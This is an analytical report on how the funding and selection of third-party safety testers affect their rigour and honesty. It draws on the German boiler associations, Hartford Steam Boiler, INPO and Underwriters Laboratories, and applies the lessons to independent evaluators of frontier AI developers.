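# Who Pays the Safety Tester: Funding Models in Product Testing and What They Imply for AI Evaluators

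## Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

In third-party safety testing, an organization examines a product, plant or software system that it neither made nor operates. Engineers have tested steam boilers, cars, electrical goods and medical implants this way, and a small group of organizations now tests artificial intelligence this way too. The people who most want the test done (buyers, neighbors, anyone the product might injure) seldom pay for it directly. The money has come from manufacturers, insurers, governments, groups of plant operators, magazine readers and charitable donors. Accountants and economists have long argued over how much the source of the money changes what a tester finds and reports.

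In this report, *tested party* means the company under examination, which different trades call the auditee, client or manufacturer. In AI, the tested parties that matter most are the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or its safety practices. American states began to write such evaluators into law in 2026, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California will designate verification organizations that can demonstrate expertise and independence. But a tester that is independent of the tested party in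 one respect can still be quite dependent on it in another.

### Five roles

For any test, someone has to pay, choose the tester, write the test, control access to the product and decide what to publish. One company can hold all five roles, and frontier AI developers come close to that today. Kalkar and colleagues observe that these developers largely determine what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees.

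The payer is whoever covers the tester's costs, and the selector is whoever chooses the tester. They are often the same, but they need not be. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside expert's review of a financial firm, appoint the expert itself and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar split for AI, in which companies pay compulsory fees into a fund and a separate administrator chooses the evaluator.

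Who selects the auditor probably matters more than who pays. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and drew up a table of idealized auditor types. Auditors selected by the company they audit have a reason to be lenient, because they want the company to select them again. Those appointed by a public body also want to be reappointed, which gives them a reason to do good work. The table summarizes expectations from the auditing literature; the nine case studies did not measure how well each type performed.

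Whoever writes the test decides which faults it can find. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and a different organization can do each. In AI, the test's author also decides whether to keep the questions secret, because a developer that has seen the questions can train a model on them. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of developers, testers and customers and switched its benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) from public to private. The gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few.

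Access is easy to overlook because testers can buy many products in a shop. But evaluators can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access, so the developer keeps some power even over an evaluator that takes none of its money. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators need good relations with developers to see the next model, and may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put those relations at risk. An evaluator can also come to depend on in-kind support, such as free model access, computing credits and office space, much as it would on a fee.

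SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, tries to keep funding separate from the choice of methods and publication within a single engagement. Developers sometimes cover its costs, but its rules forbid terms that depend on the results. SecureBio picks the methods and writes its own public report. The developer sees the report in advance and may identify confidential business information for removal, but cannot remove unfavorable findings. The developer still controls access to the model. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters and says in the report if its access was too limited, but an evaluator without legal powers can do little more.

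Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade an auditor's independence from its client on a single scale from 0 to 3. Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same reporting line gets 1, and an outside organization paid by the audited company gets 2. An auditor with enforceable access rights whom another party appoints and pays gets 3. This scale is better than a yes or no, but its top grade combines selection, payment and access, and real testers often have one without the others.

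### Certification and rating

A certification is a pass-or-fail judgment that the tested party needs to sell or insure its product. A rating is a comparative score that the tester publishes whether or not the tested party asked for it.

A certifier's customer is usually the company it judges. Where certifiers compete, a company that expects to fail with one can try another, and a certifier that raises its standard alone will lose business to the others. A certifier without competitors doesn't face that pressure, but it can abuse its position, since a company that cannot sell without approval will pay a good deal to avoid a refusal. The pass mark creates a further temptation, because when a product falls just short, a small change to one number turns a refusal into an approval.

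Unlike a certifier competing for clients, a rater doesn't depend on business from the companies whose products it tests. It needs an audience, or an insurer or government that finds the scores useful. Scores stop being useful once every product gets top marks, so the rater has a reason to make the test harder. But companies can ignore the score, sue over it, or design the product to do well on the test and not much else.

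The distinction is less clean in practice, because a rating that large buyers insist on works much like a certification. An honest company also benefits from a certificate, because it helps others believe the company's claims. *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997) notes that 94 percent of companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange issued audited accounts before federal law required it. A company that wants to be believed has little use for a tester known to be lax. Problems arise when customers cannot tell a lax tester from a strict one, or when the tested party needs the certificate and does not care whether anyone believes it.

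### The payment conflict as arithmetic

Suppose a tester has found a serious fault. An honest report may cost it the client. A shaded report, one that softens or hides the fault, keeps the client happy but carries some risk of exposure. On purely financial grounds, the tester gains by shading when

*added chance of losing the client × future profit from the client > chance of detection × penalty*

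The following figures are invented. The client is worth $10 million in future profit to the tester, and an unfavorable report adds a 30% chance of losing the client, so honesty costs $3 million on average. A shaded report has a 5% chance of being detected, and the penalty (fines, damages, lost business elsewhere) is $20 million, so shading costs $1 million on average. Shading therefore leaves the tester $2 million better off. Each reform below changes only one of these numbers.

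| Invented case | Expected cost of an honest bad report | Expected cost of shading it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% × $10m = $3m | 5% × $20m = $1m |
| Another party selects the tester, and the added chance of losing the client falls to 5% | 5% × $10m = $0.5m | 5% × $20m = $1m |
| Back-checks raise the chance of detection to 20% | 30% × $10m = $3m | 20% × $20m = $4m |
| Greater liability raises the penalty to $80 million | 30% × $10m = $3m | 5% × $80m = $4m |
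| A fixed fee cuts future profit to $3 million | 30% × $3m = $0.9m | 5% × $20m = $1m |

In theory, any one of these changes makes honesty the cheaper course. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, that tried several of them together. It also cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the left side of the inequality would predict.

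Having someone other than the tested party choose the tester helps only if the tested party cannot punish the tester in another way, such as by withholding access. A back-check, a second independent measurement that shows whether the first tester told the truth, works best on things that do not change. A developer may have already changed its AI model by the time a second evaluator arrives two weeks later. The tester's assets limit how much liability can deter it. An organization with $15 million cannot lose $80 million, so raising a fine beyond what it can pay adds no deterrence.

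The effect of a higher fixed fee depends on who chooses the tester. If the tested party does, a higher fee increases the temptation to cheat because the client is more worth keeping. But if someone else chooses and can remove a dishonest tester, a higher fee discourages cheating because the tester has more to lose. Duflo and colleagues connect this to Becker and Stigler's 1974 argument that better-paid agents are less corrupt provided that somebody supervises them. Without supervision, the evidence that higher pay helps is mixed.

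Many evaluators, including SecureBio, refuse any fee that depends on the result, a safeguard not shown in the table. This rules out an outright bribe but does not remove the incentive created by the $10 million of future work. Brundage and colleagues likewise consider payment regardless of results necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still believe that later contracts or continued access depend on favorable findings.

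The main objection to this reasoning is that the penalty assumed in the example is far too small. Antle and colleagues, writing for the American accountants' professional body, argued that any doubt about a large firm's independence threatens its revenue from every client at once. The six largest accounting firms earned more than $6 billion from audits in 1996, and lawsuits had cost them over $1 billion in 1993. If the tester in the example had twenty clients worth $10 million each, and exposure would drive away half of the other nineteen, the penalty would rise from $20 million to $115 million. The expected cost of shading would then be $5.75 million, making honesty clearly more profitable.

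With four clients instead of twenty, the same calculation gives a penalty of $35 million and an expected cost of $1.75 million, so shading is profitable again. Reputation therefore protects best where a tester has many clients and none provides much of its income, but there are very few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues mention that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, and they doubt that AI auditors could easily stay below such a threshold.

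For reputation to discipline audit firms, investors must also punish them for malpractice. In *Addressing the Auditor Independence Puzzle*, Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez (2020) argue that investors may not do so effectively, citing Enron and WorldCom as frauds that auditors had failed to uncover.

The inequality assumes a tester who knows the truth and decides whether to report it, so it leaves out self-deception. Psychological work by Bazerman and others, which Duflo and colleagues discuss, suggests that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If that is right, heavier penalties will deter false reports less than the table implies, because testers who believe their own reports do not expect to be caught. Changing who selects the tester or reducing the tester's ties to the client should still help.

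### Rigor, independence and the tightening of tests

A tester can fail by not finding a fault or by not reporting it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, quotes DeAngelo's standard 1981 definition of audit quality, which combines the two as the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. A tester that finds 90% of faults and reports half of those reports 45% of all faults, as does one that finds half and reports 90% of those, but the two testers need different remedies.

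*Rigor* here means how likely the tester is to find a fault that exists. It depends on skill, time, access and money, so even a payer with no conflict of interest can undermine a test by paying too little for it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four levels of assurance and $1 million or more at the next.

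*Independence* is how likely the tester is to report plainly what it found. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez make the same distinction between an auditor who shirks and one who colludes with management. Independence here describes the tester's conduct, which may be good despite an obvious conflict of interest or bad when none appears on paper.

These two failures are hard to notice or tell apart from outside. A clean report can mean that the product is safe, that a careless tester missed a problem, or that the tester found one and didn't disclose it. Without a back-check or an accident, the reader has little evidence to show which is true.

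The *tightening of tests* is the rise in the standard over time as products improve, accidents reveal new dangers and tested parties learn how to pass. Dave and colleagues count retiring outdated tests among an AI evaluator's ordinary duties. Somebody has to pay for research into the next test, and no single client has much reason to buy one that it might fail. AI test results also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators reassess a model whenever its developer deploys an updated version.

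### The funding models

These are the main ways of paying for the work:

- The tested party pays a fee, usually to a tester of its own choosing.
- Insurers pay, because dangerous products and plants lead to claims.
- Operators of similar plants pay together for a body that inspects them all, since an accident at one can bring public anger or new regulation down on the rest.
- Governments pay out of taxes, and either run the tests or hire someone who does.
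- Readers pay, by buying the magazine or the subscription in which the results appear.
- Donors pay, through foundations or individual gifts.
- Several tested parties pay into a pooled fund, which a body that none of them controls alone then spends.
- The law imposes a levy, a compulsory charge on tested parties that funds oversight.

Many testers mix these sources or move from one to another. AI evaluators get most of their money from donations and developers' fees, according to Brundage and colleagues, who list insurers, regulator-run pools, business customers and industry levies as possible replacements. They recommend none of them, because there is so little evidence on how they perform, but want to see progress toward one by the end of 2026.

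## Steam boilers and nuclear plants: inspection funded by the operators together

Operators of the same kind of dangerous plant can jointly hire one inspector, as boiler owners in southwestern Germany did in 1866 and America's nuclear utilities did in 1979. In both cases the operators paid and governed the inspector as a group, but no single operator could dismiss it the way a company can dismiss an auditor it has hired for itself.

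### From a brewery explosion to the TÜVs

On January 28, 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing the boiler attendant and seriously injuring four other men. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, a local history page, the boiler had cracked, the water ran low and the pressure rose. An inspector could have found the crack in time. But Baden had no boiler inspections, while Prussia had required official approval of boilers since 1831 and its officials had inspected them regularly since 1856.

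On January 6, 1866, 22 Baden businessmen founded a society to supervise and insure steam boilers. TÜV SÜD, the company that grew out of it, credits them with organizing inspection by neutral experts instead of waiting for the state. But the Baden government backed the plan, and few owners joined at first. Membership grew after an 1868 trade ministry decree called on all boiler operators to join. Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV* describes the arrangement as operators pooling their resources, following an English model. The society's budget therefore depended on how many operators joined, and it could not employ an engineer until the decree had brought in more members.

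That engineer, Carl Isambert, was 29. On his first tour of Baden he found design faults, wedged safety valves and owners who did not know how to run their boilers safely. He had far fewer complaints on his second tour, and a year later he told the society's general meeting that none of the boilers he had inspected was in acute danger of exploding. He was reporting to the people who paid him, but the long list of defects from his first tour makes it unlikely that he was set on pleasing them.

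Other regions copied Mannheim, and within ten years Germany had twenty associations. Eighty operators formed the Rhineland association in 1877. It became TÜV Rheinland, which the maker of PIP breast implants much later paid for certification work. By 1900, according to TÜV NORD, 28 associations employed 273 engineers to monitor 89,000 boilers, or about 326 boilers per engineer.

Testing became stricter gradually. For the first fifteen years, the engineers decided for themselves what counted as a sound boiler. Binding principles for testing materials came in 1881, and guidelines for calculating the dimensions of boiler bodies in 1884. The guidelines let engineers deal with some dangers before construction.

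Around 1900 the German states began to hand their inspection duties to the associations. Deutschlandmuseum attributes this to the associations' success. Meile der Innovationen adds that the change saved the states money and kept officials out of the companies' plants. Both sides would have welcomed these benefits even if the inspections had been mediocre. The associations also took on new duties. When Baden ordered the inspection of cars in 1906, it gave the job to the Mannheim society, which sent twelve boiler engineers to the carmaker Benz & Cie. for training. In 1938 the society took the name Technischer Überwachungsverein (technical inspection association), or TÜV.

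It is unclear how many explosions the associations prevented. Meile der Innovationen describes a rapid and impressive fall in explosions but gives no count. The German broadcaster DW reports that explosions still routinely leveled factories, and shows one from 1881 in Eschweiler. Both may be right, since the number of boilers was growing. Settling the matter would require a count of explosions per boiler.

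### Hartford Steam Boiler

Americans faced the same hazard and left it largely to an insurer. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* reports that boilers exploded almost once every four days in the 1850s. In 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer *Sultana* killed more than 1,800 people. Munich Re owns the Hartford company. Its figures describe the years before the company existed, so they show how serious the problem was but not whether inspection reduced it, and they don't allow a comparison with Germany.

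An association of steam users in Manchester, England, inspected boilers but did not cover losses. *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial history, says this may be why the Vulcan company was founded in 1859. Vulcan was the first to add an insurance policy to the inspection, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, Hartford's founders reasoned that insurance would give owners an incentive to have their boilers inspected and would guarantee the quality of the inspection.

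The guarantee works because the company that misses a crack also pays for the damage. In 1869 a boiler in Providence, one of 2,500 in Hartford's charge, ruptured slightly. Hartford sent an inspector at once and paid for the repair, according to a notice in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. Insurance raises the penalty for shading a report, and the insurer has to pay even if nobody proves that the inspector lied. Unlike a fine for false reporting, it therefore punishes carelessness as well as dishonesty.

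Hartford's inspectors did report problems with paying customers' boilers. In January 1871 they examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a notice reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). The company also had a reason to pay for better standards, because a safer design reduced claims from every customer who adopted it. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn't be HSB* reports that the "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for building and maintaining boilers.

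The Mannheim society's articles also provided for insurance, so it differed less from Hartford than it appears. But Hartford could offer each owner a policy, which had private value, while the Mannheim society struggled to attract members until the ministry intervened. The weakness of the insurer's incentive is that it gives the insurer no financial reason to look for dangers whose cost falls on someone it does not cover.

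### INPO's dues, visits and grades

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission concluded that meeting federal rules was not enough and urged the industry to police its own "standards of excellence." The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, inspects plants for compliance with the law, while INPO evaluates them against more demanding standards that it writes with the industry's help.

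According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, its 22 members include every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, and they supply most of its operating budget of about $110 million. That budget equals a little over $1 million a year for each of the country's 95 reactors. INPO's tax filing for 2024, in ProPublica's *Institute Of Nuclear Power Operations*, lists revenue of $118.4 million, with 94.8% from contributions and none from fees for services. Dues depend on how many sites and reactors a member has, so a member cannot lower its bill by getting a better grade or by threatening to hire someone else.

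The members also contribute staff. Employees on loan, mostly from American utilities, make up about a third of INPO's technical staff and stay for 18 to 24 months. INPO expected to borrow another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These people know how a plant works and where its problems are likely to be. They also return to the industry they evaluated, and some will later receive visits from colleagues they once evaluated.

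INPO visits each plant about every two years, alternating a full peer review by 18 to 25 people with a smaller site visit. The visitors watch operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, observe refueling and startups. They grade the plant from 1 to 5 and present the results privately to the utility's chief executive. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) defines 1 as excellent and 5 as a level at which the safety margin is substantially reduced. The grades originated in a 1983 workshop for chief executives, who wanted to know more precisely how their plants compared with the standard.

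INPO has no legal power over a utility that ignores a bad grade. INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board, which may be awkward for an executive who has to face the others at INPO's annual conference. Member executives make up most of INPO's board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility. It had never done so by 2007, when it warned that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The threat alone may have been enough, or the members may have been unwilling to carry it out.

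The insurance threat depends largely on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities that covers damage to their property and part of the cost of replacement power when a plant is out of service. Its members have told INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL checks for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. INPO says its results also affect members' premiums but gives no formula, so the cost of a bad grade can't be calculated. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that the insurers covering liability to the public did not receive the reports, so at that time the link between grades and premiums applied only to insurance for the utilities' own losses.

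### The performance record

American nuclear plants have improved greatly by most measures. In the early 1980s, according to INPO, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, median output was above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and radiation doses and workplace accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their 1980s levels. Performance remained near record highs at the end of 2024, though shutdowns had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO concedes that its current goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from 2021 levels is "proving to be challenging."

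INPO's share of this improvement is hard to isolate. Every operator joined, so there are no American plants outside INPO to compare with its members. Regulation was also changing. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, cites NRC models in which risk at representative plants fell by a factor of 3 to 7. It attributes part of this drop to NRC rules that concentrate on the most dangerous failures. Owners also had a financial reason to improve, because a plant that runs 91% of the time sells far more electricity than one that runs 63% of the time. The two bodies' data also overlap, since the NRC uses operating figures that INPO collects.

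The best outside evidence for INPO's rigor is probably the opinion of NRC staff who accompanied some of its first evaluations. They told GAO that the evaluations were effective and more comprehensive than the NRC's own inspections of plant management. The NRC carried out ten such inspections in 1981, then cut them to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

An NRC management team inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in the summer of 1984 and did not detect the potential for a series of equipment failures that later disabled the system supplying water to the plant's steam generators. The NRC then began examining the hardware of individual safety systems in depth. INPO was not responsible for the 1984 inspection, but its evaluations used a similar method and so could have missed the same fault.

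### When one member's accident harms the rest

INPO says its members support it because they recognize that any one utility's actions affect all the others. A hypothetical example shows why this could make a jointly funded inspector strict. Suppose a repair costs $30 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. If an accident would cost the plant's owner $2 billion, the repair saves the owner only $20 million on average, so a purely self-interested owner would skip it.

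But the accident would also cost each of the other 21 utilities $200 million in shutdowns, new regulation and lost public support. The repair is therefore worth 21 × $200 million × 1%, or $42 million, to them as a group. With the owner's $20 million, the total is about twice what the repair costs. The repair is worth only $2 million to each of the 21, too little to justify policing someone else's plant alone, but together they have good reason to pay an inspector who will insist on it.

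This argument is much weaker for boilers. An explosion at one brewery does not close the brewery in the next town, so the other owners lose little. That may be why so few joined the Mannheim society before the decree. Owners who stayed out also benefited from any public confidence the society earned. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) presents the society's founding as a model for a fund paid for by AI companies but leaves out the decree.

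Peer pressure works better in a small group. Twenty-two utility chiefs can know one another and remember who was in trouble last year. The German associations, which monitored about 3,200 boilers each on average, could hardly rely on peer pressure, though their engineers could still find cracks. But a small group can also become exclusive. Devanney, a critic of INPO, argues that the big utilities control it and do not welcome new competitors. He considers INPO a bloated monopoly that pursues safety without ever weighing the cost, but he does not accuse it of leniency.

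Shared liability means that operators who share a reputation also share the financial cost of an accident. NEIL's members insure one another's property, and federal law makes every reactor operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceed the first layer of liability insurance. Without such arrangements, the $200 million in the example would be little more than a guess about public opinion, which a confident executive could ignore.

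INPO's inspections depend on the regulator, which can close a plant that ignores INPO. The prospect of tougher rules for everyone is also part of why one member's accident harms the others. If the regulator steps back, INPO loses its backing and the members lose some of their reason to want a strict inspector. The NRC is now stepping back somewhat. In March 2026 it voted for a leaner oversight program that, with related changes, cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The NRC cites the industry's improved performance, much as success helped the German associations take over from state inspectors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* criticizes another change, under which plant managers would run their own security exercises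 while the NRC only watches.

### Secrecy and candor

Problems at one plant hurt all the members, so they have a reason to fix a bad plant. They also want to keep quiet about it, because the bad publicity would affect them all. INPO's evaluation reports and grades are confidential, and members avoid using its documents in lawsuits.

This secrecy has sometimes extended to the regulator's own warnings. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. One case involved badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The operators knew of the problem, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought other plants might have it too. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already warned the industry about the same problem.

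INPO officials defended confidentiality to GAO by saying that plant staff would speak less openly if their words might become public, and that utilities would become defensive and aim to meet the legal minimum instead of excellence. This is plausible, especially for a control-room operator describing a colleague's mistake. It is a weaker reason for withholding a general warning about a type of valve, because the warning can leave out who said what. The argument therefore supports keeping interviews private but does not justify all of INPO's secrecy.

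The NRC limits the damage. At the time of GAO's report, its resident inspectors had to read INPO's evaluation of their plant but could not copy it or base regulatory action on it. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any violation that a utility is legally required to report. The NRC also publishes its own ratings. For 2025, it placed five of the 95 reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which brings extra inspections (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

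Outsiders cannot use those ratings to check INPO's judgment. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO later called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed a weak safety culture at the plant. Without the plant's earlier grades, the public cannot tell whether INPO had missed the weakness or had seen it and failed to get it corrected.

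The same difficulty arises with the tightening of standards. In 2007 INPO reported that the number of plants with a grade of 1 or 2 had stayed roughly constant while its standards rose substantially, as one would expect if it kept tightening them as plants improved. But its chapter in the 2026 NRC report describes a substantial decline in the number of plants with low grades. Plants may have improved faster than the standards rose, or INPO may now be raising its standards more slowly.

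## Underwriters Laboratories: from insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

Hartford's inspectors examined boilers individually at customers' sites, but electrical goods left the factory by the thousand, and no insurer could inspect every lamp socket in Chicago. In 1894, fire insurers there paid for a laboratory to test such products. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose circled initials now appear on billions of products. Since 1917, UL has relied mainly on fees from the manufacturers whose goods it tests.

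UL itself produced much of its published history. *Engineering Progress* (2016), the fullest account, is an authorized and admiring book by Underwriters Laboratories. It draws heavily on *The Disaster Experts* (2011), by Scott Gabriel Knowles, a historian from outside the organization, and quotes a 1943 court ruling that is much less admiring of UL.

### Insurers pay, then only govern

The 1893 World's Fair in Chicago put miles of new wiring inside buildings made of jute and plaster, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and issued the policies partly because of his inspections. Merrill had already urged his Boston employers, also insurers, to have electrical equipment tested before sale. They turned him down, but the Chicago insurers agreed.

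The Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union put up the money for UL, according to *About Us*, a timeline from ULSE, one of UL's two present-day nonprofits. UL started with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to *Our History*, from the other nonprofit, UL Research Institutes. On March 24, 1894, Merrill tested an asbestos paper that was supposed to be fireproof and nonabsorbent. He found that it was fireproof but absorbent, and no good as an insulator.

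The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute. In 1895 the laboratory completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test. When it incorporated in 1901, its charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers and recommend their products to insurers. More money from the National Board helped it build a fireproof headquarters, and Merrill later put the insurers' total contribution at a quarter of a million dollars.

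UL separated its finances from the National Board's in 1917. The board wanted to stay out of lawsuits by manufacturers, after earlier trouble over wire, fire hose and acetylene equipment. Merrill wanted UL to look less like an arm of the insurance industry. According to Knowles, he feared that even the start of an antitrust case could cost UL millions of dollars in goodwill. He asked the board to stop describing UL as "under the direction of" the insurers and to say instead that they had established it.

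Manufacturers now supplied the money, but insurers kept control. In the late 1930s, 13 of UL's 15 trustees were officers of insurance companies. These details come from the 1943 ruling by a federal appeals court that UL was not a charity and owed tax on its 1937 profit of $183,000. The court found that UL served its insurer members and "the manufacturers who paid its ample fees," and that any benefit to the public was incidental. Congress added an exemption to the tax code in 1954.

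Insurers controlled UL until 1968, when a reform opened its membership to consumer representatives, government bodies and safety experts, and limited any single interest to a third of the seats on the board. For the previous fifty years, manufacturers had paid for the tests, while most of the trustees came from insurance companies that covered fire losses. This probably did much to keep UL strict, because a lenient test would have cost the trustees' own companies money.

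### How a product gets the label

A manufacturer first submits a description of its product and as many samples as UL asks for. Engineers test the samples against a written standard for that type of product. In UL's early decades, its engineers consulted manufacturers about the standards at industry conferences, then sent the standards to councils of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies. The councils also reviewed the test findings. In 1916 the average test took a month, though some took six months.

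If the product passed, UL reported the result to its branches and to the insurers who subscribed to its bulletins. The term "UL listed" comes from this practice. The manufacturer paid whether or not the product passed.

About half of the products UL tested in 1916 failed. UL gave the same failure rate in 1944, when it estimated that it had tested 375,000 products in its first fifty years. These are UL's own figures, and a high failure rate can reflect poor products as well as demanding tests. Still, a laboratory that cared most about pleasing its customers is unlikely to have failed half of their products. UL also prided itself on not acting as a consulting engineer for products that failed, so it did not have to judge designs it had helped correct.

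UL started a label service in 1906 because a good sample doesn't show that the factory will keep making the product the same way. An inspector received a handbook written for the product, checked the first lot against it, and then returned to the factory regularly, on visits UL describes as unannounced. Inspectors tested every length of fire hose.

UL increased its follow-up visits from one to four a year in 1969. In 1977 it made 254,000 factory inspections and issued two billion marks, or nearly 8,000 per inspection. Inspectors therefore never saw most labeled products, and the system depended on manufacturers continuing to follow the approved design between visits. From 1935 UL also sent out cars fitted with test equipment to examine goods in the field. UL considered this a further check on its factory inspections, though a check by the same organization is weaker than one by an outsider.

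UL's income from labels depended on how much its customers produced, and it fell by 45% between 1929 and 1932. In those years UL simplified its standards and dropped requirements that it considered unnecessary. It may have been right about them, but a tester short of money would also have had reason to do this to keep its clients. UL's account does not give enough detail to distinguish these explanations.

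### Why manufacturers wanted a strict tester

Insurers used UL's findings to judge risks. By around 1930, according to Knowles, Los Angeles and Portland had ordinances requiring a UL listing for every electrical product sold there. In the 1950s, European companies had trouble selling in the United States without the UL label, and in 1956 the American government asked a UL vice president to tour Europe to find a solution.

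Large retailers added to the demand for UL certification. UL certified thousands of products for the Sears catalog and stores, and the hardware chain Lowe's made UL its preferred certifier in 2003.

This demand made UL very unlikely to lose a client over an honest report. A manufacturer angry about a failed test could not take its product to another laboratory whose mark Los Angeles would accept. UL also had many clients. By the 1940s about 5,000 manufacturers used its label, so few of them could have hurt it much by leaving.

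John Drengenberg, who worked at UL for more than fifty years, remembers testing radios for a company in Indiana in the 1960s. One case cracked open wide enough in an impact test for someone to touch a live part. He told the manufacturer, which strengthened the case, and months later he saw the reinforced model in a Sears store. This is one employee's recollection, but it shows how the arrangement was supposed to work. The manufacturer paid for the test, and fixing the radio was the easiest way to get UL's mark.

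The same monopoly made UL slow to improve its service. According to UL's own history, parts of the staff had become "insulated and averse to customer service" by the 1970s. Manufacturers wanted faster approvals but for many years had no alternative to UL.

Outside demand for a mark also does little to ensure that the test covers the right dangers. Asbestos resists fire, and UL's work helped make it popular in houses and schools, but its fibers later proved deadly to people who inhaled them. Fire insurers had a strong interest in whether a wall would burn, but they did not pay for lung disease among the people who made or removed it. Underwriters Laboratories argues that asbestos also saved many lives, but gives no estimate to compare with the deaths.

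### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

A circuit breaker cuts the current to an overloaded circuit before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. UL's calibration tests check that a breaker can carry its rated current and that it trips quickly enough when the current is too high. Federal Pacific Electric's widely used Stab-lok breakers carried the UL label.

Reliance Electric, an Exxon subsidiary, bought Federal Pacific in 1979, and Reliance's own tests then indicated a possible defect. In July 1980, Reliance announced that Federal Pacific appeared to have obtained the UL labels for most of its breakers "through improper practices" (transcribed in InspectAPedia's *FPE Fraud Reliance Press Release*). A 1982 securities filing quoted in LegalReader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018) also called the practices deceptive.

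A New Jersey court later reached a similar conclusion in a class action. According to InspectAPedia (2007), a building-inspection site that urges owners to replace the equipment, the court found that Federal Pacific had committed fraud by claiming that its breakers met the UL tests. The site concludes that the company cheated to get its listings and to keep them. If so, it got past the factory inspections as well as the original test.

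It is much less clear how dangerous the breakers were. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, opened an investigation in June 1980, and its testing confirmed that the breakers failed some of UL's calibration requirements. Reliance replied that they would trip at most overloads, and that the currents at which they might not trip were too low to overheat household wiring. The commission announced that it could neither accept nor refute these claims (CPSC, 1983). Finding out would have cost several million dollars of its $34 million annual budget, so the commission closed the case. A note added in 2011 warns readers that the commission never decided whether the breakers were safe.

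Manufacturers' fees are not an obvious cause of this failure. Reliance and the court attributed the deception to Federal Pacific, and a company willing to cheat on tests could also have fooled a laboratory paid by insurers or taxpayers. UL's weakness was in finding the fault. Reliance discovered it with an in-house test, so a laboratory that regularly bought breakers from shops and tested them might have discovered it years earlier. But Federal Pacific had no reason to pay for this testing, and any honest competitor that paid for it would have been funding a benefit shared by all the others.

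The index of Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history has no entry for Federal Pacific.

### Competing laboratories

After Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, the agency's rules named UL as a laboratory that could certify equipment for workplaces. MET Laboratories, a smaller company in Baltimore, sued to have UL's name removed and won. In 1988 OSHA set up a program to recognize any laboratory that qualified, and in 1989 MET became the first laboratory it recognized. Laboratories from Canada, Germany, Japan and elsewhere also gained recognition, which gave their marks the same official standing as UL's.

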